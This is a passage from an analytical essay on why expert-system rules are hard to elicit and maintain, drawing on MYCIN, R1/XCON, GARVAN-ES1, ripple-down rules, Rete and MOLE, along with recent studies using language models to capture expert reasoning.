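Even if conditions can be written down, they may not exist in the expert's head in that form. Davis describes knowledge acquisition as "information transfer from an expert to a program", which suggests that the expert already has the conditions and the engineer only has to collect them. On the alternative view, the expert can make good decisions but doesn't have the conditions beforehand. The expert and the engineer create them together as they build a model that reproduces those decisions.

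Nicholson reports a theory from cognitive psychology that makes this plausible. Some theorists hold that experts have no access to the mental rules that produce their fast, practised decisions. Experts can still recall facts about their subject, and these are generally enough to build an accurate rule base if somebody knows how to turn facts into rules. Experience from the 1970s and 1980s also gives the modelling view some support. SACON's builders had to plan a chain of intermediate conclusions before they could use the expert's knowledge, and one condition in the TEIRESIAS session came from the program's statistics. Davis also accepted that an expert writing a rule may be expressing something nobody had isolated before.

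Interviews should produce disappointing results on both the tacit-knowledge and modelling views, so slow progress in interviews isn't evidence for one over the other. The views differ on what should happen after many rounds of correction. Suppose an expert and an engineer revise a rule base after each batch of mistakes, while a programmer fits a learned system to the same expert's decisions. If the rules eventually match the expert on new cases as often as the expert gives the same answer to a repeated case, little that mattered was impossible to put into words. If the rules stop improving and the learned system still matches the expert much more often, the tacit explanation becomes more likely.

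A fair test would give both systems the same facts. A physician may notice that a patient looks ill when nobody has recorded it, and then the rule base lacks a predicate. A missing predicate is a different problem from a condition that no one can express.

Another experiment could test whether the expert already has the conditions before an engineer asks for them. Two engineers would work separately with the same expert. If the conditions already exist, the engineers should return with much the same ones, but if each engineer is building a model, the two models could differ and still be equally accurate. Nicholson's two methods were equally accurate, which fits either view, but comparing the conditions they produced could help decide between them.

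*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether knowledge that experts leave unsaid can be put into words. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and written a three-step guide to answering pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write another guide from 320 tutoring conversations that included experts' replies. They tested the guides on 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths. People without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview guide and disappeared with the guide based on conversations. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the interview guide.

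The experts' replies therefore seem to have contained something useful that the interviews had missed and that could be passed on in ordinary sentences. The new guide told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement, while the interview guide mentioned encouragement only as one option among many. Nearly all the improvement was in how caring the replies were, and the two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness.

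The scores are also an imperfect measure of expertise. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote replies using its own guide and marked them itself, and they scored higher than the experts' own. The study shows that some of what experts leave out can be written down, but not that all of it can.

### Leaving the reasoning in ordinary language

If the loss comes from forcing judgement into IF-THEN form, one solution is to leave out the rules. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, describe a method for recording expert reasoning in ordinary language to train language models. An expert and a questioner talk through one decision at a time. The questioner looks for steps the expert has skipped and sometimes changes an unstated assumption to see whether the conclusion still holds. An hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 samples. Zou and Xu say this avoids the "forced translation into IF-THEN rules" that held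 back the knowledge engineers of the 1980s.

Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because nobody in it wrote any rules. It compared 20 samples from conversations about fiction with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Zou and Xu served as the expert and the questioner, and three language models scored the samples from 1 to 5. The conversations scored 4.80 for natural reasoning, against 1.30 for the written samples. However, hesitation and self-correction raise this score, and the method deliberately keeps both in the transcripts. The scores for making the expert's unstated assumptions explicit, which matters most here, were 2.85 for conversation and 2.88 for writing alone. The written samples also contained more information for their length.

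Zou and Xu (2026) write in *Creative Quality Alignment* that they first tried a more rigid format. They split literary quality into six dimensions, divided those into smaller ones and had people score each separately. This failed because a judgement such as "this paragraph does not work as a whole" did not belong to any single dimension. Their explanation is that adding up separate scores ignores how the dimensions affect one another, but they give no figures for the failure. The objection is fair against a scoring sheet but much weaker against IF-THEN rules, because a rule with several conditions applies only to a particular combination of them.

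Putting expert knowledge into ordinary language also loses some of it. Zou and Xu accept that this is true of any way of making such knowledge explicit, and they deliberately leave out purely intuitive reactions, such as a feeling that a sentence doesn't read right. When they trained a small language model on about 100 of their samples, it became better at telling good literary choices from bad ones, with a p-value of 0.041. But they had tested the model at seven points during training and picked this one partly for its p-value, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Training also lowered the probability the model gave to passages from published fiction.

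## Why do conditions get harder to write as the rule base grows?

Even an expert who can state every condition has to make each new rule work with the existing ones, which gets harder as the rule base grows. Suppose a guard, either a game character or a warehouse robot, should challenge intruders. One rule seems to be enough: IF someone is in the closed area, THEN challenge them.

The guard then challenges a colleague, so the author adds a rule to let colleagues pass. During an alarm drill, the guard should send people to the exit, and a hurt guard should radio for help. Each exception is easy to write, but two or three can apply at once.

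| Colleague? | Drill on? | Guard hurt? | Exceptions that apply | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none | challenge |
| yes | no | no | colleague | let pass |
| no | yes | no | drill | send to the exit |
| no | no | yes | hurt | radio for help |
| yes | yes | no | colleague, drill | send to the exit |
| yes | no | yes | colleague, hurt | ask the colleague for help |
| no | yes | yes | drill, hurt | radio for help |
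| yes | yes | yes | all three | ask the colleague for help |

The exceptions conflict in four of the eight situations. The author can resolve two of these conflicts by ranking injury above the drill and the drill above the colleague. In the other two, the guard is hurt and meets a colleague, and the right action is to ask the colleague for help. None of the existing rules includes that action, so the author has to add a fifth.

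### Counting the situations

Each new yes/no fact doubles the number of possible situations, because each earlier situation can now occur with the fact true or false. Three facts give 8 situations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

The author doesn't need 1,024 rules for ten facts, because a rule applies regardless of the facts it doesn't test. A rule that tests *k* of the ten facts covers 2^(10−*k*) situations, so the drill exception covers 512. Suppose the seven extra facts include whether it is raining, whether it is the weekend and whether the guard's radio works. Each row of the table now stands for 128 situations. Rain and weekends change nothing, and the radio matters only when a hurt guard has no colleague to ask. One more rule, to pull the fire alarm, covers that case.

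GARVAN-ES1 was an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests at a Sydney hospital. Its data, shown in Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, included 20 facts with two possible values each. Even without laboratory results, these facts allow more than a million combinations, but a rebuilt version of the system needed only about 550 rules.

Most of the effort goes into finding the few situations that need a rule. Ten facts form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and any of these combinations could be an exception. An expert can quickly dismiss most of them, but has to think of them first. R1's experts recalled most special situations only when a mistake reminded them, and waiting for mistakes is slow. If injuries, drills and broken radios each occur independently on one shift in a hundred, all three coincide on about one shift in a million.

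### Why the list of conditions never ends

The count of 1,024 assumes that somebody has listed the ten facts. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy argues that no such list is complete for ordinary actions. In his example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however many requirements the rule writer lists, anyone can think of another. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. It also applies to the guard's challenge, since the intruder must be able to hear the guard and understand the language.

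McCarthy illustrates the problem with a puzzle in which six people have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. A solver proposes walking to a bridge, since nobody has said there isn't one. After the questioner rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When told the intended answer, the solver objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's solution is a form of default reasoning, in which a program assumes that things are normal unless it has a reason to think otherwise. The author writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. McCarthy calls this step circumscription and defines it with a formula:

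```
if   A(Φ)   and   for every x, Φ(x) implies P(x)
then for every x, P(x) implies Φ(x)
```

In the guard example, P(x) means "x prevents the challenge", and A is the known facts about P. Φ is a guess at a narrower list of obstacles, and A(Φ) means that the facts would still be true with Φ in place of P. If they would, the program may conclude that there are no obstacles outside Φ. For example, if the only known fact is that the guard's injury prevents the challenge, a list containing only the injury fits, so the program assumes that nothing else prevents it. If the known facts include no obstacle, the empty list fits, and the guard goes ahead.

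Unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion here, because the program may learn of another obstacle. Some people had suggested using probabilities instead, since bridges and sea monsters are unlikely. McCarthy replied that we settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before we have thought of a sea monster, let alone estimated its probability.

With default reasoning, the rule writer no longer has to list every obstacle before the program can act. The writer still has to state that a guard who has lost his voice cannot make a challenge, or the program will assume that he can. McCarthy accepts that in real life circumscription, his form of default reasoning, produces only a conjecture, and that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

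In a closed world, though, the list ends. By convention, a puzzle contains only what its text and common sense imply, so the solver can treat the result of circumscription as certain. A game is similarly closed, because a sea monster can appear only if a programmer has made one. Someone writing rules for a guard in a game could in principle go through everything in the game, at least until the next update adds more, but someone writing rules for a warehouse robot has no such list to go through.

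### How rules interfere with one another

Even with a fixed list of facts, two sensible rules can be wrong together. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, define the main faults, which are easy to produce with the guard:

- Rules conflict, or contradict each other, if they can apply in the same situation but give incompatible results, like "let colleagues pass" and "send everyone to the exit" during a drill.
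- Rules are redundant if they apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- One rule subsumes another if both give the same result but the other has extra conditions. "IF a drill is on, THEN send the person to the exit" subsumes the same rule with "and it is raining" added.
- A rule is missing if a situation calls for a decision and no rule supplies one.

Suwa and colleagues wrote a program to find these faults in ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on experimental cancer treatments. The checker first collects the rules that determine the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs. It then lists every property those rules test, builds a table with a row for each combination of values, and marks which rules apply in each row.

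One such table covered the dose of the drug Cytoxan. The rules tested whether blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. These three conditions give eight combinations, as in the guard's table. The checker found a redundant pair of rules, a conflicting pair, and two combinations with no rule. It drafted the missing rules and left the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

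During ONCOCIN's development, the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also once proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense. When the builders discussed why, they realized that several yes/no properties were different values of a single property. Merging such properties can remove many situations at once. If the guard's rules treat "standing", "kneeling" and "lying down" as separate yes/no facts, there are eight combinations, but a single property called posture has only three values.

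A program can't identify impossible combinations by itself, so an expert has to rule out cases such as the pregnant men and alcoholic infants that Suwa and colleagues mention. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, add that an apparent fault may be only a symptom. For example, if one rule makes another redundant, someone may have left a condition out of the more general rule. The overlap may also be deliberate, because a general rule can serve as a default when the more specific one fails. Preece and colleagues would still have the checker report it, since the pair might work incorrectly under control code that tries rules in a different order.

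Later checkers looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a Lockheed program that also finds unnecessary conditions and rules that lead back to one another in a circle. But a table can only combine facts that already appear in a rule. If no rule mentions the radio, no checker of this kind will report a missing rule for what the guard should do when the radio is broken.

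Rules can also affect each other indirectly, when one changes a fact that another tests. This became a practical problem at the Space Telescope Science Institute, where a rule-based program turned astronomers' requests into detailed plans for the Hubble telescope. Eight months after the program began operating, its main designer handed it over to a colleague who had little experience of it. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) explains that the rules were grouped into files by purpose. A newcomer could easily find examples to copy, but could not easily tell what a new rule might disrupt elsewhere.

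Lindenmayer and colleagues described a tool they had not yet built. It would draw an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first can create a fact that the second tests. To add a rule, the maintainer would follow the arrows to the rules it could affect. The number of arrows divided by the square of the number of rules would measure how interconnected the system was. Ten rules allow 100 arrows and 500 rules allow 250,000, although most pairs of rules are unrelated.

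According to *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's builders assumed that rules would be independent enough for an expert to add one without looking at the others. They had to qualify that assumption, partly because of the certainty factors.

### Tuning the numbers

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN team's history, reprints a 1976 email argument about weights. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many weak clues certainty factors between 0.05 and 0.2. MYCIN ignored conclusions at 0.2 or below, so a weak clue counted only when combined with others. By MYCIN's formula, two clues at 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is below the cutoff, and a third raises the total to 0.271. Adding a rule for a third clue can therefore activate every rule that depends on the conclusion.

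Bill Clancey, another member of the team, objected that adjusting weights in this range destroyed the independence of the rules. He argued that clues that mean something only together belong in one rule, where an expert can see whether the combination makes sense. Yu had considered this but thought it would take far more rules, one for each combination, with no assurance of having covered them all. Yu's small weights avoided the need to write a rule for every combination, but they made the rules depend on one another. Jan Aikins, a colleague, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making Yu's rules perform worse.

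Splitting an "or" into separate rules causes a similar problem. Suppose an expert thinks that A, B or C suggests a disease with certainty 0.5, and writes one rule for each. If all three signs are present, MYCIN calculates a certainty of 0.875, although the expert might have meant 0.5 however many signs the patient had. The builders knew this but never changed it, because they saw no clear need.

One fault with the numbers was in the control code. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule at 0.8 then lowered it to 0.199, just below the threshold. In about 1977 the builders changed the formula so that the same evidence gave more than 0.99, which was much easier than correcting the weights rule by rule would have been.

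In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with the same organisms | Cases with the same therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
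| 5 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The therapy hardly changed until the scale was reduced to 0, 0.5 and 1, and even then seven out of ten patients would have received the same drugs. If Yu's smallest weights were still in the rules, the five-interval scale would have rounded 0.05 to zero without changing any patient's treatment. The system seems to have been less fragile than Clancey feared in 1976.

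MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so errors had little chance to build up. One drug also works against many organisms. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a University of Texas lecture note, adds that MYCIN, as a precaution, treated for every organism with a certainty factor above 0.2. A program that had to name the single most likely organism would probably have been more sensitive to errors.

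The experts made little use of the fine scale anyway. Apart from conclusions that were certain, their choices clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, which is close to calling evidence strong or weak. So for a task like MYCIN's, an expert's time is better spent choosing the right conditions than deciding between 0.6 and 0.7. But Clancey and Cooper didn't change the conditions, so their test doesn't measure how much more the conditions matter. Measuring that would require removing or altering conditions and rerunning the same cases.

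Some weights also substituted for missing conditions. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The weight therefore combined the likelihood of the infection with the harm of missing it, and nobody could separate the two by reading the rule.

### Attaching exceptions where the errors occur

GARVAN-ES1, the thyroid program, went into routine use in 1984 and grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, by which time it had become difficult to maintain. Compton and Jansen concluded from this experience that experts always justify why a decision is correct rather than report how they reached it. The justification is sound only in the context in which they give it. An expert who says "because the patient is sick" is distinguishing this patient from another the expert has in mind, but an ordinary rule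 base applies the condition to every patient.

Compton and Jansen's solution, ripple-down rules, keeps each justification in its context. Gaines and Compton give an example from the thyroid data. A patient had low readings on two tests, which led to one diagnosis, and a high reading on a third, which triggered an exception with diagnosis 11. The right answer was 15. The correction takes four steps:

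1. The program identifies the rule that gave the wrong answer and retrieves the stored case for which somebody had written that rule.
2. It shows the expert how the two patients differ.
3. The expert chooses one or more differences as the conditions of a new rule. Here the new patient was sick and the earlier one was not, so the condition was "sick is true".
4. The program attaches the new rule as an exception to the faulty one and stores the new case with it.

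The program checks the new rule only for patients who would otherwise have received the faulty rule's answer, so the new rule can't change any other patient's diagnosis. The expert doesn't need to know what the other 500 rules contain.

For the guard, the rules might look like this after a colleague, a stranger in a drill and a colleague in a drill have each received the wrong treatment:

```
IF someone is in the closed area THEN challenge them
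    EXCEPT IF the person is a colleague THEN let them pass
        EXCEPT IF a drill is on THEN send them to the exit
    OTHERWISE, IF a drill is on THEN send them to the exit
```

The author had to write the drill rule twice, because the exception for strangers does not apply to colleagues. Keeping changes local can mean repeating knowledge, and if the drill procedure changes, somebody has to find both copies. This repetition doesn't seem to have made GARVAN-ES1 larger. The rebuilt version had about 100 fewer rules than the original, and they were simpler. Builders went from writing about two rules a day to ten an hour, although those working on the new version already had years of cases and a settled list of properties.

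The method then had a harder test in PEIRS, a system that added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, it started routine work with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. Kang, Preston and Compton report in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that a pathologist wrote the rules, and a knowledge engineer was needed only to set up the data at the start. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

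The company Pacific Knowledge Systems developed the method further, and its customers' pathologists typically take a minute or two to add a rule. One rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and 10 hours or less in each later year, or roughly two minutes per rule overall. R1's first 750 rules took about two and a half hours each. Compton has a small shareholding in the company, but a more important caution is that the two minutes cover only selecting the conditions, after the pathologist has noticed the error and the reason for it while reading the report, whereas R1's figure covers a whole project.

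Ripple-down rules make exceptions easy to add, but people discover which exceptions are needed through everyday use. That worked well at St Vincent's because a pathologist checked the system's comments, so a wrong one did little harm. It would work less well for rules about what an armed guard should do in a drill, where a mistake could hurt someone before the rule is corrected.

The expert's choice of conditions still matters. Later versions of the method can reach several conclusions about one case, so a new rule may have to exclude many stored cases. The program compares the new case with one stored case at a time, and the expert adds conditions until the rule no longer fits any case it should exclude. Kang and colleagues tested how much the choice of conditions matters, using programs that simulated experts with varying levels of skill. Those with at least some skill built rule bases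 about as accurate as a standard learning program's, but one that chose conditions at random did not.

### Describing the product instead

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment, a job much like R1's. Some of the products changed almost as fast as those in XCON. PROSE used a structured description of each product, listing its parts and the values each part could take, instead of thousands of rules about what to do next.

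The description of one type of shelf, for example, gives it seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, signal and monitoring. A small rule attached to the shelf limits the number of signal packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs, so a shelf with two monitoring packs can hold at most five signal packs. AT&T's product experts already wrote such "compatibility rules", and Wright and colleagues kept them because the experts were used to thinking in that form. PROSE still used conditions but tied each one to the part it described, so changing a rule affected only a small piece of the knowledge base.

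When someone loaded a revised description, the software compared it with all the others and reported contradictions before anyone tried to configure an order. Such checks are practical partly because the description language is deliberately limited, with no "not" and no full version of "or". AT&T's engineering drawings also listed every item customers could order and when they could order it, which made the product a closed world. When AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product, the developers updated the knowledge base without changing the application programs that used it.

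The knowledge base made up only 15 per cent of the code for that product. Most of the rest was conventional software that AT&T could reuse for others, although each product still needed its own user interface.

The guard's author could borrow the idea by listing who is allowed in each area and having the challenge rule check only that list. Adding a cleaner or a visiting electrician would then require a new entry in the list instead of a new exception to the rule. The drill and the injury would still need their own rules, because they change what the guard should do even when permissions stay the same.

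## Is the control code as easy as the claim says?

PROSE's product descriptions listed parts and limits, and contained almost no instructions about what to do next. MYCIN and R1 had such instructions scattered through their rules, so some of the work that looks like writing conditions was actually work on control.

Bill Clancey discovered this while building GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students with MYCIN's rules. Students want to know why a doctor asks one question before another, but MYCIN had no record of the reasons. So in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) analyzed the rules to find out what each condition was for.

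### Rule 543

Clancey's main example is a rule about steroids, which weaken the immune system and so let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

```
IF    1. the infection that requires therapy is meningitis
  and 2. only circumstantial evidence is available
  and 3. the infection is bacterial
  and 4. the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN  there is evidence for E. coli (certainty 0.4)
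      and two other bacteria
```

The order of the four conditions doesn't change the rule's logical meaning, since all of them must hold. But MYCIN works backwards from the question and tests the conditions from the top. To test the first, it runs every rule that could identify the infection. To test the third, it runs every rule about the type of meningitis, including the rules for viral, fungal and tuberculous cases. It tests the fourth condition, about steroids, last. If that condition came first, MYCIN would test it before establishing that the patient had meningitis.

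Clancey calls the first three conditions context clauses. They restrict the rule to the right patients and control the order in which MYCIN pursues its goals. A similar rule about alcoholism, Rule 535, starts with the same three conditions and then requires that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks. It would be useless if it came last, because MYCIN would already have asked.

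Clancey set aside the conditions that supplied context or screened out pointless questions, and the vast majority of MYCIN's rules had only one condition left. The conditions he set aside are not purely for control, since a rule about bacterial meningitis has to exclude viral cases. But if an author put them in the wrong order, the rule would be medically correct and still behave badly.

MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Nobody had chosen this order, so the program considered alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 was older than Rule 543. In one consultation that Clancey reprints, it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, infections caught in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. A doctor would normally suspect a particular disease and choose questions to test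 that suspicion.

Some rules did little except control others. Rule 092, which started the consultation, had three conditions: gather information about the patient's cultures and current drugs, determine whether the organisms in the cultures need treatment, and consider what other organisms the treatment should cover. Its action was to determine the best therapy. These conditions are steps in a procedure. They and the context clauses made MYCIN establish that there was an infection, then its type, then whether it was bacterial, and then which bacteria to treat. Clancey had to work out this plan by drawing diagrams of the rule base.

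Other rules make sense only to a reader who knows a particular feature of the control code. Rule 086 is about whether an organism grows in oxygen:

```
IF    1. the aerobicity of the organism is not known
  and 2. the culture is more than 2 days old
THEN  the organism is an obligate aerobe (0.5)
      or facultative (0.5)
```

The rule's first condition mentions the same property as its conclusion. MYCIN runs all rules of this kind after the ordinary ones, so "not known" means that no other rule has reached a conclusion. The rule's author therefore doesn't have to write a long list of conditions to exclude everything the other rules cover. But a physician can't write or check such a rule without learning how MYCIN schedules it. *Knowledge Engineering* concedes that MYCIN's builders were wrong to assume that experts could ignore the control structure, and rules like this help to explain why.

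The mixing also made the rules hard to reorganize. When Clancey's group rebuilt the knowledge base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, the group needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules did.

MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice without an explicit record of its strategy. Clancey says the uniform rule format let the team build and test the program quickly when people knew little about expert systems. MYCIN also tried all the relevant rules, so a poor order probably hurt its questions more than its advice. Simple control was good enough for giving advice, but it was inadequate for teaching and made the program harder to change.

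### R1's rules about goals

R1's rules had the same mixture. McDermott prints one with eight conditions, which applies when R1 is fitting modules into a cabinet. The first two conditions are that this is the current subtask and that R1 has already chosen a module to try. The other six concern the equipment, for example that the module is a multiplexer interface (which connects terminals), that it has no panel space yet, and that a suitable backplane has enough free slots. The action switches R1 to another subtask, checking for panel space, rather than placing the module.

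Some of R1's rules contained no knowledge of computers. McDermott had given each subtask a rule to test whether R1 had reached the subtask's goal. R1 didn't need these tests because it never had to undo a placement, so a subtask was finished when none of its other rules applied.

The 1980 rewrite deleted these tests, which made up about 100 of R1's 750 rules. It also removed about 50 rules that fetched component data and 150 that the team could merge or simplify, and it added about 50, which left 500. So more than an eighth of what looked like R1's configuration knowledge was control. The tests probably took little effort to write, since in the prototype each was only an empty version of the other rules in its subtask.

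The rewrite took four people about four person-months, longer than the original prototype had taken. McDermott was surprised by the time it took and by how much smaller the program became. The team already had most of the knowledge it needed and spent the time finding a cleaner way to organize it. That work doesn't fit into a simple division between writing conditions and writing control code.

### Separating the steps from the products

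Digital wanted XCON, as R1 was now called, to be easier to change, so it developed RIME, a rule language that separated knowledge about products from the steps of problem solving. In the multiplexer rule, the need for panel space is a fact about a product, while the decision to check for that space before placing the module is a step in solving the problem. An engineer who understands only the product should be able to change the facts about it without disturbing the problem-solving steps.

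*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) was written while Digital was still writing the RIME version, so it covers only that version's potential to be easier to maintain. It is good evidence that the old mixture had become a serious problem, but it can't show how the new version fared after several years of product changes.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) write in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that a major difficulty with large rule bases is that nobody has clearly specified what job each rule does. Specifying it can be hard even for people who know the program well. Bachant (1988) writes in *RIME* that XCON ran every day and performed well, but that Digital's understanding of XCON's task still seemed incomplete when the company considered building a tool to acquire the program's knowledge. By then Digital had thousands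 of working conditions and was still trying to describe the method they belonged to.

Yen and colleagues built a language, CLASP, that makes the separation explicit. A CLASP rule specifies only when to perform an operation. Separate pieces of code, called methods, describe how to perform it in different situations, and each operation has its own procedure for choosing among its methods.

Their example is a car that displays its status when the driver opens the door. One method warns of low tyre pressure and another of low brake fluid. CLASP normally prefers the most specific method and, if several remain, runs only the one that the programmer defined last. If the car had both faults, the driver would then see only one warning. The programmer can avoid this by setting the display operation to run all the remaining methods. One method, such as using a ladder, is enough for an operation like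 climbing.

Conflict resolution may therefore differ from one operation to the next, even though it is part of the supposedly reusable loop. CLASP makes the choice of method visible and easy to change, but someone still has to make that choice. Yen and colleagues illustrate the maintenance benefits with a simple example, so we don't know how much time the approach would save on a program like XCON.

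### Making the loop fast

The simple control loop is short, but it retests every rule on every cycle. Charles Forgy, the designer of OPS, found that older systems spent up to 90 per cent of their time on these tests, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

Most of the work is repetition, because each action changes only a few facts and most tests give the same result as before. *The Rete Algorithm*, a page from the manual for the rule engine Jess, says the computation in each cycle is on the order of *R* × *F*^*P*, where *R* is the number of rules, *F* the number of facts and *P* the average number of conditions in a rule. *P* is an exponent because a rule can compare facts with one another, as R1's rules compare modules with backplanes, and the program may have to try every combination. With 100 facts, a rule with three conditions has a million possible combinations, and 500 such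 rules have 500 million. A sensible program rejects most of them early, but the computation still rises steeply as rules gain conditions.

Forgy's solution was the Rete algorithm. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) attribute its efficiency mainly to two features. The algorithm tests a condition once even if several rules contain it, and it stores the results so that it redoes only the tests that a new fact affects.

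The three drug rules from the earlier hand run show both savings. Rule A has three conditions, rule B two and rule C three, so a loop that checks every condition makes eight tests per cycle. Rules B and C share two conditions, "the organism is *Bacteroides*" and "no drug is chosen yet", so there are only six different tests.

| Cycle | What is new | Tests in the simple loop | Tests with sharing and stored results |
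|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all the starting facts | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | the organism is *Bacteroides* | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | the drug is chloramphenicol | 8 | 1 |
| Total | | 24 | 8 |

Rete arranges the tests in a network and passes each new fact through the parts that concern it. The network also stores partial matches, such as a module and a backplane that together satisfy the first few conditions of a rule. When a third fact arrives, the program only has to combine it with the stored pairs. Forgy, in *Rete*, reports that people had used the algorithm in systems with a few hundred to more than a thousand conditions and facts.

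R1 was still too slow, even with a good algorithm. It originally took 2.5 minutes per order. Larger orders and the second run for incomplete ones doubled that to 5 minutes, and the move from a PDP-10 to a VAX tripled it to 15. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, so each step took nearly a second. The version of OPS that R1 ran on already used Rete, but Forgy's team had written it in LISP, a flexible language that was slow on these machines.

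Forgy's new interpreter was in BLISS, a language closer to the hardware. Timing studies suggested that an average order would then take about 1.5 minutes on the same VAX, a tenfold improvement with no rules changed. This part of the control code therefore determined whether R1 met Digital's two-minute limit.

In 1994, Doorenbos reported in *Combining Left and Right Unlinking for Matching a Large Number of Learned Rules* that, with an improved version of Rete, five out of seven test systems learned more than 100,000 rules without a significant increase in the computation needed for matching. That is about 16 times as many rules as XCON had in 1987.

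Matching was a hard problem, but it didn't have to be solved again for every subject. The reading list of Apache KIE, an open-source project for rule engines, still starts with Forgy's paper and includes Doorenbos's thesis. Specialists took years to develop such engines, but a team that writes rules for insurance claims can use one without thinking about how it works, so the control code is easy for that team, as the claim says.

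### Rules about rules

Even with a fast engine, the programmer still has to specify what the program should investigate first. One way to keep such decisions out of the ordinary rules is to write meta-rules, which are rules about when to use other rules. Davis added them to MYCIN in the 1970s. For pelvic abscesses, for example, Meta-Rule 002 makes MYCIN try rules that mention the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of bacteria, before rules that mention gram-positive rods.

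Clancey thought this was only a partial solution. Meta-Rule 002 exists because a doctor should consider common causes first, and *Enterobacteriaceae* are the more common cause of pelvic infections, but the rule states neither the principle nor the medical fact. Every type of infection with different common causes would need its own meta-rule, and each would rely on the same principle without stating it.

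NEOMYCIN separated its diagnostic strategy from its medical knowledge. One of its meta-rules is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", which comes after a similar rule for common causes. Neither rule mentions a disease. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up which bacteria are labelled as unusual causes in the knowledge base and investigates each in turn. In principle, the same meta-rules could guide the diagnosis of car faults if somebody labelled their common and unusual causes.

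The labels are extra work, though. Clancey warned that the approach could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", who might need considerable help and patience. NEOMYCIN also had some hidden control. The order of its meta-rules made it consider the alternatives at one level before going into more detail, but no rule stated that preference. Still, anyone who wanted to change it had to look in only one place.

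### A method that knows what is missing

MOLE, a program that Carnegie Mellon researchers described in 1986, went further and fixed the whole method of diagnosis in advance. Eshelman and McDermott, in *MOLE*, base it on two assumptions. Every abnormal finding has an explanation, and one should not accept two explanations if one will do. The program works roughly as follows:

1. It asks which of the main symptoms are present.
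2. It considers every hypothesis that could explain them.
3. It looks for facts that favour one hypothesis over its rivals.
4. It combines the evidence and accepts the hypothesis that explains a symptom best.
5. If a symptom is still unexplained and more questions could help, it returns to step 3.
6. It rejects any hypothesis that it doesn't need to explain a symptom.

One of the systems MOLE diagnosed was a steel mill. If a sheet comes out too narrow, a roll may be worn, the tension between the rolls may be too high, or the sheet may have been too narrow when it went in. If another part, the looper roll, is also oscillating, only a worn roll explains the oscillation. A worn roll also explains the narrow sheet, so MOLE accepts that cause and rejects the other two.

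MOLE uses the same method to decide what to ask an expert. Suppose the expert says that the worn roll was the wrong answer. The oscillation then has no explanation, which violates the first assumption, so MOLE asks what else could cause it. In another case there is no oscillation, and MOLE identifies the tension as the cause of the problem, but the expert thinks a worn roll is just as likely. MOLE then asks whether anything could have prevented the oscillation. The expert may recall that worn rolls don't usually cause oscillation when the steel is a soft alloy, and MOLE adds this as a new condition.

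R1's experts also remembered missing knowledge when they saw a mistake, but a person had to work out what to ask them. MOLE could work out the questions itself because each fact had a definite role, such as a symptom or an explanation. MYCIN's rules could connect almost any facts, so they gave a program much less information for choosing questions.

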